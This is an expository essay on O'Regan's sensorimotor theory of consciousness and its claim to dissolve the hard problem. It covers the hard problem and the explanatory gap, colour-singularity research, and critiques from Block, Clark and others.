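# Kevin O'Regan's claim that the sensorimotor theory dissolves the hard problem of consciousness

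## What is the hard problem, and what does O'Regan's theory say?

In 2001 the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published the sensorimotor theory of consciousness, an account of perception and experience that O'Regan has continued to develop. Neuroscientists who study consciousness usually look for the brain activity that produces it. O'Regan thinks no such activity exists, because having an experience, such as seeing red or feeling the softness of a sponge, is a way of interacting with the world. If he is right, the "hard problem" of consciousness, which many philosophers regard as the deepest puzzle about the mind, comes from a confusion about what experience is.

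### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

The hard problem, named by the philosopher David Chalmers, is why physical processes should come with any experience at all. An organism has experience, in a phrase Chalmers takes from Thomas Nagel, when there is something it is like to be that organism. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers contrasted the hard problem with what he called the easy problems, such as how people tell stimuli apart, how they report their own mental states, and how being awake differs from being asleep. Each easy problem concerns a function, something a person or a brain does, and scientists explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two to work out, but he saw no obstacle in principle.

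Chalmers's example is colour. Light reaches the retina, the visual system discriminates and categorises it, and the person has a sensation of vivid red. Even if neuroscientists explained every step of the discriminating and categorising, they could still ask why this processing does not go on "in the dark", with no sensation. Chalmers contrasts this with genetics. To be a gene, something only has to store and transmit hereditary information, so someone who accepts that DNA does this but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". Chalmers argues that someone who accepts the whole account of colour discrimination can ask why it comes with a sensation without any such misunderstanding.

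Another philosopher, Joseph Levine, had described a related difficulty twelve years earlier in *Materialism and Qualia* (Levine, 1983). He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could do everything people associate with heat, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand, and after that there is nothing more about heat to understand. The firing of C-fibres helps explain why a person pulls away when a sharp object pierces the skin and excites nerve endings. But it does not explain why pain feels the way it does, because nothing about the firing fits that feeling better than it would fit another. Levine called this an "explanatory gap".

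Levine's explanatory gap and Chalmers's hard problem are different ideas, though writers often run them together and Chalmers himself borrows Levine's phrase for the distance between functions and experience. Levine's gap is a missing link between a description of the brain and a description of what an experience is like, and it concerns what people can understand. He started from Saul Kripke's argument that statements such as "pain is the firing of C-fibres" must be false, and deliberately weakened it to claim that such a statement may be true and still leave something unexplained. Levine says outright that his argument does not show that materialism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Chalmers asks why the world contains experience, and his answer goes further. He argued in 1995 that experience needs a new, nonreductive kind of explanation, and by 1996, as Silverman (2017)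 notes in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*, he rejected physicalism altogether. A materialist can therefore accept Levine's gap without following Chalmers. O'Regan switches freely between the two names.

### Two questions about experience

Both labels cover more than one question. Susan Hurley and Noë distinguish an absolute gap from comparative ones in their 2003 paper *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*. The absolute question is why brain processes come with any experience at all. The comparative question is why an experience has this quality and not another. It arises both between the senses (why is this activity seeing and not hearing?) and within a single sense (why is it an experience of red and not of green?).

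Levine's paper contains a good example of the comparative question. A scientist can describe what happens physically when someone looks at a ripe McIntosh apple, and do the same for a ripe cucumber. Neither description explains why the apple looks red to that person and the cucumber green, and it seems just as easy to imagine the two colours swapped. Chalmers's remark about processing in the dark raises the absolute question, which would remain open even if someone had matched every brain state to its quality. Hurley and Noë worked only on the comparative gaps and left undecided whether their approach would help with the absolute gap.

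O'Regan's statement of the hard problem contains both questions. In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness* (2014), he asks what about the brain's red-sensitive circuits makes them create a "red" feel rather than a "green" or "onion flavor" one, and what makes them create any feel at all. "Feel" is his everyday word for what philosophers call phenomenal experience or qualia.

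### O'Regan and change blindness

O'Regan studied theoretical physics in England and moved to Paris in 1975 to work in experimental psychology at the Centre National de Recherche Scientifique, the French national research organisation. He wrote his doctorate on eye movements in reading. That work led him to the old puzzle of why the world appears to stand still even though the eyes jump several times a second and every jump shifts the image on the retina.

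One common explanation was that the brain pastes successive snapshots into an internal panorama, using a signal about eye direction to position each one. The measurements that O'Regan and Noë (2001) review in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* make this hard to believe. If the signal exists, it registers an eye movement as much as 200 milliseconds before the movement begins, and it becomes accurate only about a second after the eye has landed. In 1992 O'Regan had proposed that the brain builds no panorama. Instead, the world serves as an "outside memory", and viewers get the details they want by moving their eyes or shifting attention. People feel that they see everything at once because they see whatever they check. O'Regan and Noë borrow a comparison with a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever someone opens the door.

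O'Regan and Noë report that the idea of an outside memory prompted a series of experiments. A sudden change in a scene normally attracts attention. If an experimenter hides the change with a brief blank, or flashes blotches elsewhere in the picture at the same moment, nothing draws the viewer's attention to the change, and a viewer with no stored panorama has nothing to compare the new picture with. O'Regan and his collaborators found that people in these conditions often miss very large changes in plain view, an effect known as change blindness. This finding did much to shape and spread O'Regan's view of vision. In a companion article of the same year, *What it is like to see* (2001), O'Regan and Noë list change blindness among the theory's predictions.

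The finding bears most directly on how much of a scene the brain stores, which is a narrower question than what experience is. O'Regan and Noë call their proposal a general framework and say that experiments cannot directly verify a framework of that kind, so they do not offer their data as a test in the ordinary sense.

### Seeing as something a person does

The 2001 paper opens with an objection to every theory in which some brain mechanism generates experience. Several researchers had linked consciousness to coherent oscillations among neurons, at around 40 to 70 cycles per second. Even if these oscillations correlated perfectly with consciousness, one would still have to ask why they generate it, since the coherent oscillations studied in other fields do not. A more exotic mechanism, such as quantum processes inside neurons, would raise the same question.

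O'Regan and Noë propose that seeing is "a way of acting", a particular way of exploring the surroundings. The rules linking what the perceiver does to how the sensory input changes make it seeing rather than hearing or touching. They call these rules sensorimotor contingencies.

O'Regan and Noë explain the idea with a story about engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic*. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the lights and dials on the control panel no longer mean anything. The engineers can still work out which readings come from the cameras and which from the robot arms by pressing buttons and watching which readings change and how. They say the brain is in a similar position. Neither the nerve signals from the eye nor the place in the cortex where they arrive carries a label that marks the signals as visual, but the signals change in characteristic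 ways when the body moves.

One such law for sight concerns eye rotation. When an eye turns, the image on the retina shifts and distorts in a way that depends on the size of the movement, the optics of the eye and the spherical shape of the retina. For example, a straight line that the eye is looking at falls along a great arc on the inside of the eyeball, and the curvature of its image changes if the eye then looks at a point above the line. Hearing has no law like this, since moving the eyes doesn't affect the sound reaching the ears. Turning the head, however, changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other.

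These laws depend on the build of the sense organs, and O'Regan and Noë use them to answer the comparative question about differences between senses. Their answer is meant to replace an idea from the nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller, whose modern followers hold that sight differs from hearing because its signals travel along different nerves to different parts of the brain. O'Regan and Noë object that this does not explain why one set of nerves gives rise to seeing. Other sensorimotor laws depend on the objects perceived, and O'Regan and Noë use these to explain differences within a sense. For example, a round coin projects an ellipse when it tilts, and a surface reflects different light as the lamp or the viewer moves. They suggest that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo as it or the viewer moved.

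The theory also requires a perceiver to be "tuned" to the sensorimotor laws, as a working missile guidance system is tuned to the way its target shifts and shrinks in its sights when the missile turns or slows down. This mastery is practical. People cannot list all the changes that a curved surface undergoes as their eyes travel over it, but they notice at once when new glasses alter those changes. To be aware of what they see, perceivers must also use this mastery in thinking, planning or speaking, a condition that O'Regan later calls cognitive access.

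Parts of the theory were not new in 2001. O'Regan and Noë name the neuroscientist Donald MacKay as their main inspiration. MacKay had pointed out that a person who holds a bottle without moving receives very little sensation from it, yet feels a whole bottle in the hand. He thought this was because the nervous system is ready for the changes that would follow if the hand slid up to the neck or down to the label. O'Regan and Noë claim to have added attention to laws that depend on the sense organs themselves, and a stronger thesis about experience. They hold that exploring the world in this way *constitutes* visual experience, rather than causing a separate experience inside the head. On their account, brain processes enable the perceiver to do this exploring.

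The laws apply most directly to the comparative question. *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition* (2025), a review of research on the theory, describes the 2001 paper as addressing one part of the hard problem, why different sensory experiences feel different. O'Regan similarly writes, in a summary of his 2011 book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, that the book begins with the quality of experiences and leaves aside, at that stage, what makes anyone actually experience them. Silverman reports that O'Regan accepts that sensorimotor laws alone do not settle the absolute question. To address it, O'Regan adds cognitive access and the "presence" that sensations have and thoughts lack.

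### How O'Regan's wording has moved

O'Regan has described the theory's effect on the hard problem in several ways over more than twenty years. In 2001 he and Noë wrote, "There is no explanatory gap." They first say that their view bridges the gap, but then correct this to say that it shows the gap is an artefact of a mistaken conception of experience. That conception treats qualia as properties of states that occur inside a person. O'Regan and Noë reply that experiences are things people do, not states, so nothing fits the philosophers' notion of qualia. They conclude that the usual conception of phenomenal consciousness "must be (and can be) rejected", and that no puzzle then remains about how to explain it. They anticipate the objection that sensorimotor skills bridge the gap no better than neurons do, and answer that "there is no feat to be accomplished" by either. They also insist that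 they do not deny that experience has a qualitative character.

Around the time his book appeared in 2011, O'Regan discussed the theory with the neuroscientist Paul Verschure on a Convergent Science Network podcast. He called his approach "a scientific trick" that lets people think about feel in a new way. But he also said it lets them solve the mysteries of feel, including the one he considered most profound, why a feel is like something rather than like nothing.

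In 2014 O'Regan instead wrote that the trick is to try to "dissolve" the hard problem, not solve it. He argued that the problem is hard only because the terms in which people discuss consciousness are unclear, and that it goes away once people define them clearly. He added that this does not "explain away" qualia, because the approach takes the felt quality of sensation seriously and gives answers that scientists can test. He said one should probably not call the approach a theory in the sense of something that provides explanations. He described it as a way of thinking, and called the attempt to extend it to every sensation a "wager".

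O'Regan used the word "theory" again in January 2023, in the *Frontiers in Psychology* article *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"*. The article offers "a path toward a scientific theory" of the hard problem that would explain why experiences feel like something rather than nothing. O'Regan argues that the sensorimotor approach "avoids" the explanatory gap because it describes experience in everyday language about what people do and never has to translate from the language of neurons. He calls the analysis tentative and open to debate, and says he aims to show that the approach supplies a method for studying "what it's like", not to give a definitive account of it.

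## What does "feel is not generated" mean, and how would it remove the problem?

O'Regan has changed his descriptions of the theory more often than the argument behind it. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever feature of the brain scientists find to go with seeing red, one can still ask why that feature gives an experience of red, and not one of green or none at all.
2. The question never gets a final answer because it treats a feel as a product, something that a mechanism in the brain has to make. This is a mistake about what sort of thing a feel is.
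3. Having a feel consists in interacting with the world in a particular way. The brain enables the interaction without producing the feel.
4. Scientists therefore have no generating mechanism to look for, and the problem of how the brain generates experience goes away.

### Why finding the right neurons would not help

O'Regan and Noë raised the objection in 2001 against theories that tie consciousness to neural oscillations, and later gave a simpler version with the philosopher Erik Myin in *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'* (O'Regan, Myin and Noë, 2005). They imagine a scientist who finds that oscillations at 100 Hz (cycles per second) reliably produce a sensation of red, and oscillations at 200 Hz a sensation of green. The scientist still could not explain why the slower rhythm goes with red. They compare neural activity to a written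 code, in which words need letters but get their meaning from how people use them rather than from the letters' shapes.

O'Regan took the regress further on the Convergent Science Network podcast. Suppose that in everyone, certain neurons correlate perfectly with the sensation of red, and others with the sensation of green. A scientist who is asked why the red neurons give a red feel might point to a neurotransmitter that only those neurons have. One can then ask why that chemical gives a red feel. If the answer is that it has an extra nitrogen atom, the same question arises about the nitrogen. O'Regan concludes that the barrier is logical, so further measurements would not remove it.

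Philosophers who reject O'Regan's theory accept much of this. Ned Block, who thinks that experience has its basis in the brain, agrees that nobody can yet say why a particular brain state goes with a particular experience. As Silverman points out, Block treats this as a limit of present knowledge, whereas Chalmers concludes that experience is not physical. O'Regan concludes instead that neuroscientists are looking for the wrong sort of thing, but the regress alone does not show which of the three is right.

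It may also understate what neuroscience can explain. In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), responding to Hurley and Noë, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that a good neural theory could explain how the brain makes visual information available for action and speech, and so why someone who sees an approaching ball ducks and reports that it is looming. That would be more than naming a brain area that is active during seeing. Clark allows that such a theory might still not explain the specific quality of seeing, and the regress holds for that quality.

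### Feel as a category mistake

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the term "category mistake" famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the University is. The visitor has taken the University for one more building, when it is the way all those places are organised. Ryle thought philosophers since Descartes had made the same mistake by treating the mind as a ghostly extra thing inside the body.

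O'Regan makes this criticism of neuroscientists who look for the activity that generates consciousness. In his view, they still treat a feel as a substance that the brain secretes, even though they do not believe in ghosts. On the podcast he contrasted things, such as a cup, with abstractions, such as force, pressure or predator. An animal is a predator because of what it does to other animals, so a biologist who dissected one to find the organ that generates "being a predator" would be confused. O'Regan counts feel as an abstraction too, along with life, his favourite comparison.

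Ryle's visitor has no further question once somebody explains what a university is. Chalmers said that explaining what genes do also leaves no further question, but he denied that this holds for experience, so he would reject the comparison with predators from the start. To show that neuroscientists have put feel in the wrong category, O'Regan needs a convincing account of the right one.

### What softness consists in

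His best example, which he credits to Myin, is the softness of a sponge. O'Regan argues that the softness lies in how the sponge gives way when someone presses it. This is a sensorimotor law, and laws don't have locations in the brain. On his view, then, a neuroscientist who looked for the neurons that generate the feel of softness would not find them.

The brain still has a large role in O'Regan's theory, which he describes in most detail in his debate with Block (2012), *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"*. When someone presses something soft, the brain activates the muscles, the fingers press, and the input from the skin changes. The brain then detects that this relation between pressing and yielding matches one it has met before, which the person has learned to classify as softness. It also detects that the interaction is tactile and has the marks of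 a real engagement with the world, such as the input changing immediately when the body moves. O'Regan calls this whole condition being "tuned" to the laws of softness. The person becomes conscious of the softness by having cognitive access to these classifications.

O'Regan denies that the many mechanisms involved in movement and sensation generate the softness, either alone or together. People can also feel the same softness when they press a sponge with different fingers and muscles, which involves different neural signals. When Verschure suggested on the podcast that all these actions and sensations together "give" a person the feel, O'Regan corrected him, saying that they "constitute" it.

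The argument depends on the difference between generating, enabling and constituting a feel. If the brain *generated* a feel, the feel would be a further product, as light is a product of a lamp. To *enable* a feel is to make possible the activity it consists of, and to *constitute* a feel is to be that activity. A dancer's muscles enable a waltz and the steps constitute it, so no further mechanism is needed to turn the steps into a waltz.

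O'Regan uses the sponge example to argue against the idea of swapped qualities, which Levine had illustrated with the colours of an apple and a cucumber. O'Regan finds it inconceivable that a soft sponge could feel hard to someone and a hard one soft, because feeling softness requires by definition that the sponge give way, and it gives way only if it is soft. But someone who believes in swapped qualities can reply that when two people press the same sponge and it yields equally to both, what the yielding is like may still differ between them. O'Regan's definition rules this out because it includes only the pressing and the yielding, and his opponent thinks it leaves out the feel.

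A feel can also continue when sensory input nearly stops. O'Regan and colleagues say that the feel of driving a Porsche lies mainly in how the car handles. A light touch on the wheel makes it swerve, and pressing the accelerator makes it shoot forward, while a tractor would hardly respond. If a driver on the motorway briefly closes both eyes, lets go of the wheel and lifts a foot off the accelerator, the driver receives very little input but still has the feel of driving a Porsche. The feel consists in being engaged in driving and relying on implicit knowledge of what the car would do.

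They then imagine that someone removes everything except the seat at that moment. The driver would keep having the feel until the loss became obvious. This version of the example is awkward for the theory because the driver is no longer interacting with a car, so the feel seems to depend on the driver's condition.

### True by definition

In the debate, O'Regan describes what happens when someone squeezes a sponge, then says that this is what experiencing softness means: "It is a matter of definition, not a matter of fact." He infers that nothing generates the feel, in the brain or anywhere else.

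If "feel is not generated" is true by definition, no brain scan could refute it and no experiment could confirm it. Change blindness and other findings may show that the definition is useful, but not that a feel really is an interaction. Even if everyone agrees to use "feel" for a way of interacting, a critic can avoid the word and still ask why interacting with a sponge is like anything for the person doing it.

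To block that move, O'Regan needs a definition that captures what people meant by "feel" all along. He claims to have one, and said on the podcast that what people "really mean" by having a feel is that they are interacting with the world in a certain way. But this claim about ordinary meaning could be false, and philosophers who can easily imagine swapped qualities or duplicates without experience evidently mean something else.

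O'Regan said that the robot in the *Terminator* films would feel pain, because a robot that behaves in the way people call having a feel has one. Verschure remarked that this risked being true by definition, and O'Regan answered, "That's right." He defends the definition as useful. In 2014 he said it was surprising that finding proper definitions leads to scientific advances, and suggested that clear definitions let researchers see how objective phenomena are related.

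Silverman, who is sympathetic to the theory, quotes a later paper in which O'Regan says that once people are precise about definitions, the task of explaining consciousness "melts away". Silverman thinks many readers will balk at this. People who think they are directly acquainted with what experience is like might accept that it is a form of behaviour if someone discovered this, but they will not accept it as a matter of definition. To them, O'Regan can seem to be denying outright that consciousness exists.

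In his own solution, Silverman uses definition only to settle which capacities to call conscious, as biologists might decide whether to call a virus alive. He addresses the hard problem with a separate argument against "zombies", imagined beings that have all our physical and cognitive capacities but no experience. He proposes that what it is like to be a creature is just what it is to perceive and think as that creature does, described from its own point of view. Zombies perceive and think, so there would be something to describe from their point of view, and he argues that they are therefore impossible. Silverman expects opponents to say that this begs the question, and he presents it as a rival intuition. Still, his argument addresses the possibility of zombies instead of merely excluding it by definition.

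### Does moving experience out of the head close the gap?

Some readers take the theory to argue that the explanatory gap lies between the brain and experience, that experience does not come from the brain alone, and that no gap therefore remains. Dell'Anna and Paternoster (2013), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Sensorimotor Approach*, attribute this reasoning to sensorimotor theorists and reject it. They argue that even if experience depends partly on the body and its surroundings, the brain is still part of the process, and the theorist still has to show how the parts outside the head help determine what the experience is like.

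Chalmers's formulation of the hard problem makes the objection stronger. He asked why physical processes come with experience, and a hand squeezing a sponge is a physical process. We can still ask why it doesn't happen without experience, just as we can about the activity of neurons.

Dell'Anna and Paternoster also use a dilemma from Clark. Sensorimotor theorists say that experience is partly "virtual", meaning that it consists partly in what the perceiver could do, as when a hand that touches only a few spots on an object feels the whole of it. If the rest of the experience is not virtual, they still have to explain how that part arises. If all of it is virtual, the claim needs a justification that Dell'Anna and Paternoster cannot find. O'Regan and colleagues had noticed the danger in 2005. They warned that their comparison with a refrigerator light misleads, because it suggests a momentary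 sensation each time someone checks. In that case, they wrote, "We would be back to the explanatory gap." They preferred the Porsche for this reason, since its feel consists in the driver's whole engagement with the car. That commits them to the claim that experience consists entirely of activity, which the Porsche example illustrates but does not prove.

O'Regan can reply that he has not moved experience from the head to the hand, because he equates experience with a law, and a law has no location. This is a fair answer to the charge of relocation, but it means that the step from "not in the brain" to "no gap" works only for someone who already accepts that experience is not a product.

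### Training the brain or making up the experience

Clark's main objection is to the claim that interaction constitutes experience. He distinguishes what causes an experience from the machinery in which it takes place. He mainly targets Noë and Hurley, who held that this machinery can extend beyond the brain and drew part of their evidence from sensory substitution. In the original experiments, blind people used a camera connected to a grid of tactile stimulators on their backs. After practice in moving the camera, they reported that the sensations of touch faded and something like vision replaced them. Clark accepts that the movements were crucial to the learning, but they may only have tuned neural circuits that are afterwards sufficient for the experience on their own.

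Clark also gives a tentative reason for thinking that the machinery of conscious experience is in the head. Experience may require groups of neurons to synchronise to within thousandths of a second, and signals that pass through the muscles and the rest of the body are too slow for that. The body and the world could then drive the process without being part of it. Karina Vold replies in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* that this reason is not well grounded and would not hold up against foreseeable technology. Clark accepts that direct links between brains and machines might overcome the limit on speed. His point about training does not depend on speed, so Vold's objection does not affect it.

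In the debate with Block, O'Regan says that the cortical changes that accompany sensory substitution happen because the brain has grasped new sensorimotor laws, and that they don't cause the new experience. Clark could agree that learning the laws reshapes the cortex, but he asks what is needed for the experience once the learning is over. O'Regan made a large concession to Block on this question.

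Block described a brain in a vat that happens, by chance, to be in the same state as the brain of someone seeing red. O'Regan agreed that the person would be experiencing red, provided that the illusion of a physical environment was perfect and the brain had encoded the person's past. But he said the experience is the interaction with the world that this brain state would usually enable, not the brain state itself. He considered the vat a pathological case, like a hallucination, in which a person mistakes the situation for a real interaction.

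But if someone can experience red while interacting with nothing, that experience cannot consist in an interaction. O'Regan has to fall back on his earlier claim in the debate that the quality of an experience depends on the laws the brain has registered as applying, whether or not they do apply. This fits Clark's picture of a trained brain that is enough on its own. It also undermines the argument that soft and hard could not be swapped, because a feel of softness no longer requires a soft sponge. O'Regan is left with a claim about explanation, that a brain state counts as an experience of red rather than green because of the law the brain is tuned to. Clark observes that a similar proposal from Hurley and Noë leaves the machinery of experience in the head.

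### Is an interaction less mysterious than a brain state?

Block applies the regress to O'Regan's own theory. He asks why it should be less mysterious for a certain experience to accompany a pattern of behaviour, or a brain's being tuned to that pattern, than to accompany a brain state. Clark makes the same complaint about Hurley and Noë, whose account he calls "equally silent" on why seeing has its specific quality. He notes that they admit this.

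O'Regan answers with an argument about language. He argues that telling people softness involves squishing something brings them closer to knowing what it is like, while telling them it involves certain neurons firing does not. In his view, descriptions of what people do are naturally related to descriptions of what they experience. A theory that starts from brain states needs an arbitrary rule to match each state to an experience, and O'Regan says his approach needs no such rule.

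Block thinks that softness fits this argument trivially, because the words already link the feel to the action. A dictionary defines "soft" as yielding readily to touch or pressure, and "feeling" an object can mean handling it. Block's own brain-based view can accept that an experience of squeezing something soft involves representing an activity. O'Regan agrees that the case is trivial and admits that the link is harder to make for red, but he bets that the approach will work there too.

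A match in vocabulary may also appeal to readers because of what they remember. "It gives way when I press it" tells them what softness is like because they have pressed soft things before. Someone who had never had a sense of touch could understand the sentence and still not know what softness feels like. The argument also fits poorly with O'Regan's definition. If feeling softness simply is pressing something that yields, there are not two descriptions to match, and their similar vocabulary explains nothing further.

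Block believes honesty requires admitting that nobody yet has the concepts to close the gap. He borrows Nagel's analogy and compares people today to early Greek philosophers who hear that matter is energy but have no way to understand it. He bets that the missing concepts will come from neuroscience sooner than from "sensorimotor science".

The regress remains an objection to anyone who treats a neural correlate as an explanation, but it also applies to O'Regan's laws. If a scientist wrote down the exact law for how light from a red surface changes as the surface turns, one could still ask why interacting under that law feels like seeing red. O'Regan can dismiss the question only if having the feel is nothing more than interacting in that way. His grounds for saying so are his definition of feel and the hope that other feels will turn out to resemble softness.

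## Does what works for softness also work for red, pain and dreams?

O'Regan expects every feel to turn out to be like the softness of a sponge. He and Block agree that softness is an easy case, so they mostly debate red. Block chose red because hardly any particular action goes with it. To show that seeing red consists in a sensorimotor law, defenders of the theory need to identify that law.

### A law for red

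O'Regan's main evidence comes from a study with David Philipona, a colleague at his Paris laboratory. *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities* (Philipona and O'Regan, 2006) describes surfaces by how they change light. The human retina has three types of colour receptor, called cones, which respond most strongly to short, middle and long wavelengths respectively. Their response to any light can be described by three numbers, one for each type.

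Philipona and O'Regan calculated these three numbers for the light falling on a surface (*u*) and for the light coming off it (*v*). Both change when the surface moves from sunlight into shade. But for each surface, a single 3 × 3 matrix *A* turns the first set of numbers into the second under any natural light:

*v* = *Au*

The matrix leaves no more than about 1.5% of the variation unexplained, so it is a compact description of how the surface changes light.

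The matrix for a grey surface multiplies all three numbers by the same factor. The matrix for most coloured surfaces has three different factors, called eigenvalues, each of which scales the signal along its own direction. If one or two eigenvalues are close to zero, the reflected light can vary in fewer ways than the incoming light. Philipona and O'Regan call such a surface "singular". They score how singular a surface is by dividing its largest eigenvalue by the middle one and the middle one by the smallest, then taking the higher ratio.

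Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) illustrate this in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities* by plotting cone responses as points in three-dimensional space. As the lighting changes, the points for a pale pink surface spread out in all three dimensions, those for a strong yellow stay close to a plane, and those for a strong red, green or blue stay close to a line. For the red, green and blue surfaces, the responses of the three cone types rise and fall in nearly fixed proportions, which could make these surfaces easier to identify in different lights.

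Philipona and O'Regan compared the scores with the World Color Survey, in which about 2,640 speakers of 110 languages picked the best example of each of their basic colour words from standard colour samples called Munsell chips. Apart from black and white, the most popular choices were close to what English speakers call red, yellow, green and blue. The most singular chips were in the same four regions. The yellow chip matched exactly, and the red and green chips were one step away. The singular surfaces were also close to the "unique hues", the shades of red, yellow, green and blue that show no trace of any other hue.

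### How strong is the match?

In *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, Johnson and Wright pointed out that Philipona and O'Regan had compared the two patterns without measuring how similar they were. Philipona and O'Regan had also said that all four colours were within one chip of the survey's peaks, but blue was off by two steps in hue and two in lightness. Only 38 of the 110 languages had basic words for all four colours, and many used one word for both green and blue. This makes it harder to argue that people everywhere name these colours because the surfaces are special.

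Johnson and Wright also objected to the score. A surface with eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.4 gets a ratio of 2.5, while one with 0.4, 0.22 and 0.1 gets 2.2, although its smallest eigenvalue is much closer to zero. In *Reply to Johnson and Wright*, Philipona and O'Regan (2008) accepted that one could question the use of ratios, but replied that this score was the one that matched the survey. They said they had no theory of why it did, and called the match a "very troubling coincidence" that such a theory would have to explain.

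Witzel and his co-authors later measured how well a coloured chip's singularity matched how often people chose it. Across 320 chips, the correlation was 0.64, so singularity accounted for 41% of the variation in people's choices. They then changed the lights, the receptors and the surfaces to find out which of them the match depended on.

The choice of lights made little difference unless they all came from one end of the spectrum, in which case the match disappeared. Fluorescent lamps gave almost the same result as daylight (40%), and randomly generated lights still gave 32%. Many artificial receptors with sensitivities quite unlike those of human cones also picked out much the same chips, as long as they covered the whole visible spectrum.

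The choice of surfaces mattered most. The original chips were the most saturated, or vivid, available for each hue and lightness, and some hues come in more vivid versions than others. When Witzel and colleagues evened out saturation by using duller chips, singularity accounted for only 2% of the variation in choices. They note that this test is unfair, because people had chosen from the vivid chips and would rarely pick a dull one as the best example of red. When they kept the original chips and corrected for saturation statistically, singularity still accounted for 29%. So the match seems to be real, but part of it reflects how vivid the chips were.

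It's also unclear how much there is to explain. Webster's (2020) review of research on blue and yellow, *The Verriest Lecture*, leaves open whether these hues are special at all.

### What the colour studies leave out

The singularity score helps explain why people might treat red as a more basic colour than, say, orange. But it doesn't explain why red looks red and not green, since vivid red and vivid green surfaces are singular in the same way. O'Regan has to look for that difference in the full matrices, which differ for each colour. He could then argue that the relations among the matrices match those among the colours as people see them.

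Silverman argues that the matching pattern would not explain why each colour looks the way it does if two colours could swap places without disturbing any of the similarities between colours. He accepts an argument by the psychologist Stephen Palmer that such a swap is impossible, because the pattern of similarities is not symmetrical. But every colour could look a little darker without affecting the pattern. Silverman also mentions Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any. She could memorise the matrix for red and apparently still not know what red looks like.

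Silverman responds to this problem by adopting the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal that experiencing a colour is simply experiencing the ability to tell it apart from other colours. On this view, a colour's look could not change unless that ability changed too. But anyone who can imagine all the colours looking darker will think the proposal leaves something out, and the correlations cannot settle that disagreement.

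The colour studies also provide little evidence about action. Philipona and O'Regan's calculations cover lights, surfaces and receptors, but not movement. Witzel and colleagues connect the findings to action by pointing out that natural light usually changes slowly, so most fast changes happen when someone moves or tilts an object. That is plausible, but a neuroscientist who thinks the brain generates experience could accept every number in both studies. The brain might have come to treat surfaces that reflect light predictably as special.

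### Which laws count?

Block began the 2012 debate by asking which sensorimotor laws determine the quality of an experience. He suspected that O'Regan could identify the right laws only by checking which ones fitted the experience, and so would assume what he was trying to explain.

Block's first example was the afterimage. Someone who stares at a red rectangle for a minute or two and then looks at a sheet of white paper sees a green rectangle. If the paper moves further away, the rectangle looks bigger, an effect known as Emmert's law. Block said this is roughly the opposite of what happens with real objects, yet the colour of an afterimage can look much like that of a surface.

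O'Regan had a good answer to this. A red afterimage excites the cones much as a red surface does, and when the eyes move, the input changes as it would if they were following a moving red object. That is why it looks red and seems to move with the eyes. People also see it fade and change size in a strange way. So the unusual laws describe what the afterimage looks like, as his theory predicts.

Block next cited an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy. They placed rectangular blocks 5 to 70 degrees from where people were looking, and measured the gap between thumb and forefinger as each person reached for one. The grip was about as accurate at 70 degrees as at 5, although by a standard measure people's conscious ability to tell objects apart is only about a tenth as good at 70 degrees. Block concluded that some of the laws that guide the hand contribute nothing to how things look.

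O'Regan replied that *all* the laws that affect behaviour contribute to the quality of an experience. On his view, part of what it is like to see out of the corner of the eye is being able to grasp things accurately, or to step over a kerb without looking down.

This means he doesn't have to choose among the laws, but an object at 70 degrees is barely visible, and gripping it accurately doesn't seem to make it look any clearer. O'Regan could say that the person lacks cognitive access to this part of the quality, since he already allows that an absent-minded driver can experience a red light without being conscious of it. But then an experience can have qualities that the person doesn't notice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those qualities are part of what the experience is like for that person.

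### One law for seeing, imagining and dreaming

Block then challenged O'Regan to name a single sensorimotor law that applies to seeing red, deliberately imagining red and dreaming of red, but not to the same experiences of green. Afterimages did not meet this challenge, because they begin in the eye, whereas people can imagine or dream of red with no light reaching their eyes.

O'Regan answered that in vivid imagery, and perhaps in dreams, the brain becomes active in much the same way as in normal seeing. The experience is therefore similar, until the person moves and finds that the usual laws don't hold. A dreamer may not notice, because people have lower standards of evidence when they're asleep. But O'Regan thinks faint mental images are more like thinking about red things, and lack the presence of real sensations.

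Block readily agreed, because this was his own theory. He said that O'Regan was now explaining the similarity by a shared brain state and appealing to sensorimotor laws only in the case of seeing. He compared this to defining water as the stuff that comes out of taps and falls from the sky or, where there are no taps or skies, as anything with the same hidden structure. All water has that structure, H2O, in common, so the definition doesn't need to mention taps or skies.

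O'Regan maintained that the same explanation covers seeing and dreaming. In both cases, he said, the quality of the experience depends on which law the brain has registered as applying, even though in a dream that law doesn't actually apply. On his account, someone who imagined squeezing a sponge vividly enough would feel its softness, if they had already learned the relevant laws.

### What does it mean for a brain to be "tuned"?

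Block asked what it means for the brain to register a law, or to be "tuned" to one. If it means thinking about the law, then O'Regan is using cognition to explain sensory quality, although he had introduced it only to explain how a quality becomes conscious. If it means being able to act in a certain way, then the brain can be tuned to a law when the person isn't feeling the quality. Block was able to squeeze a sponge while he wrote, but he wasn't feeling anything soft. O'Regan rejected both readings, and Block concluded that "tuned" was just a metaphor.

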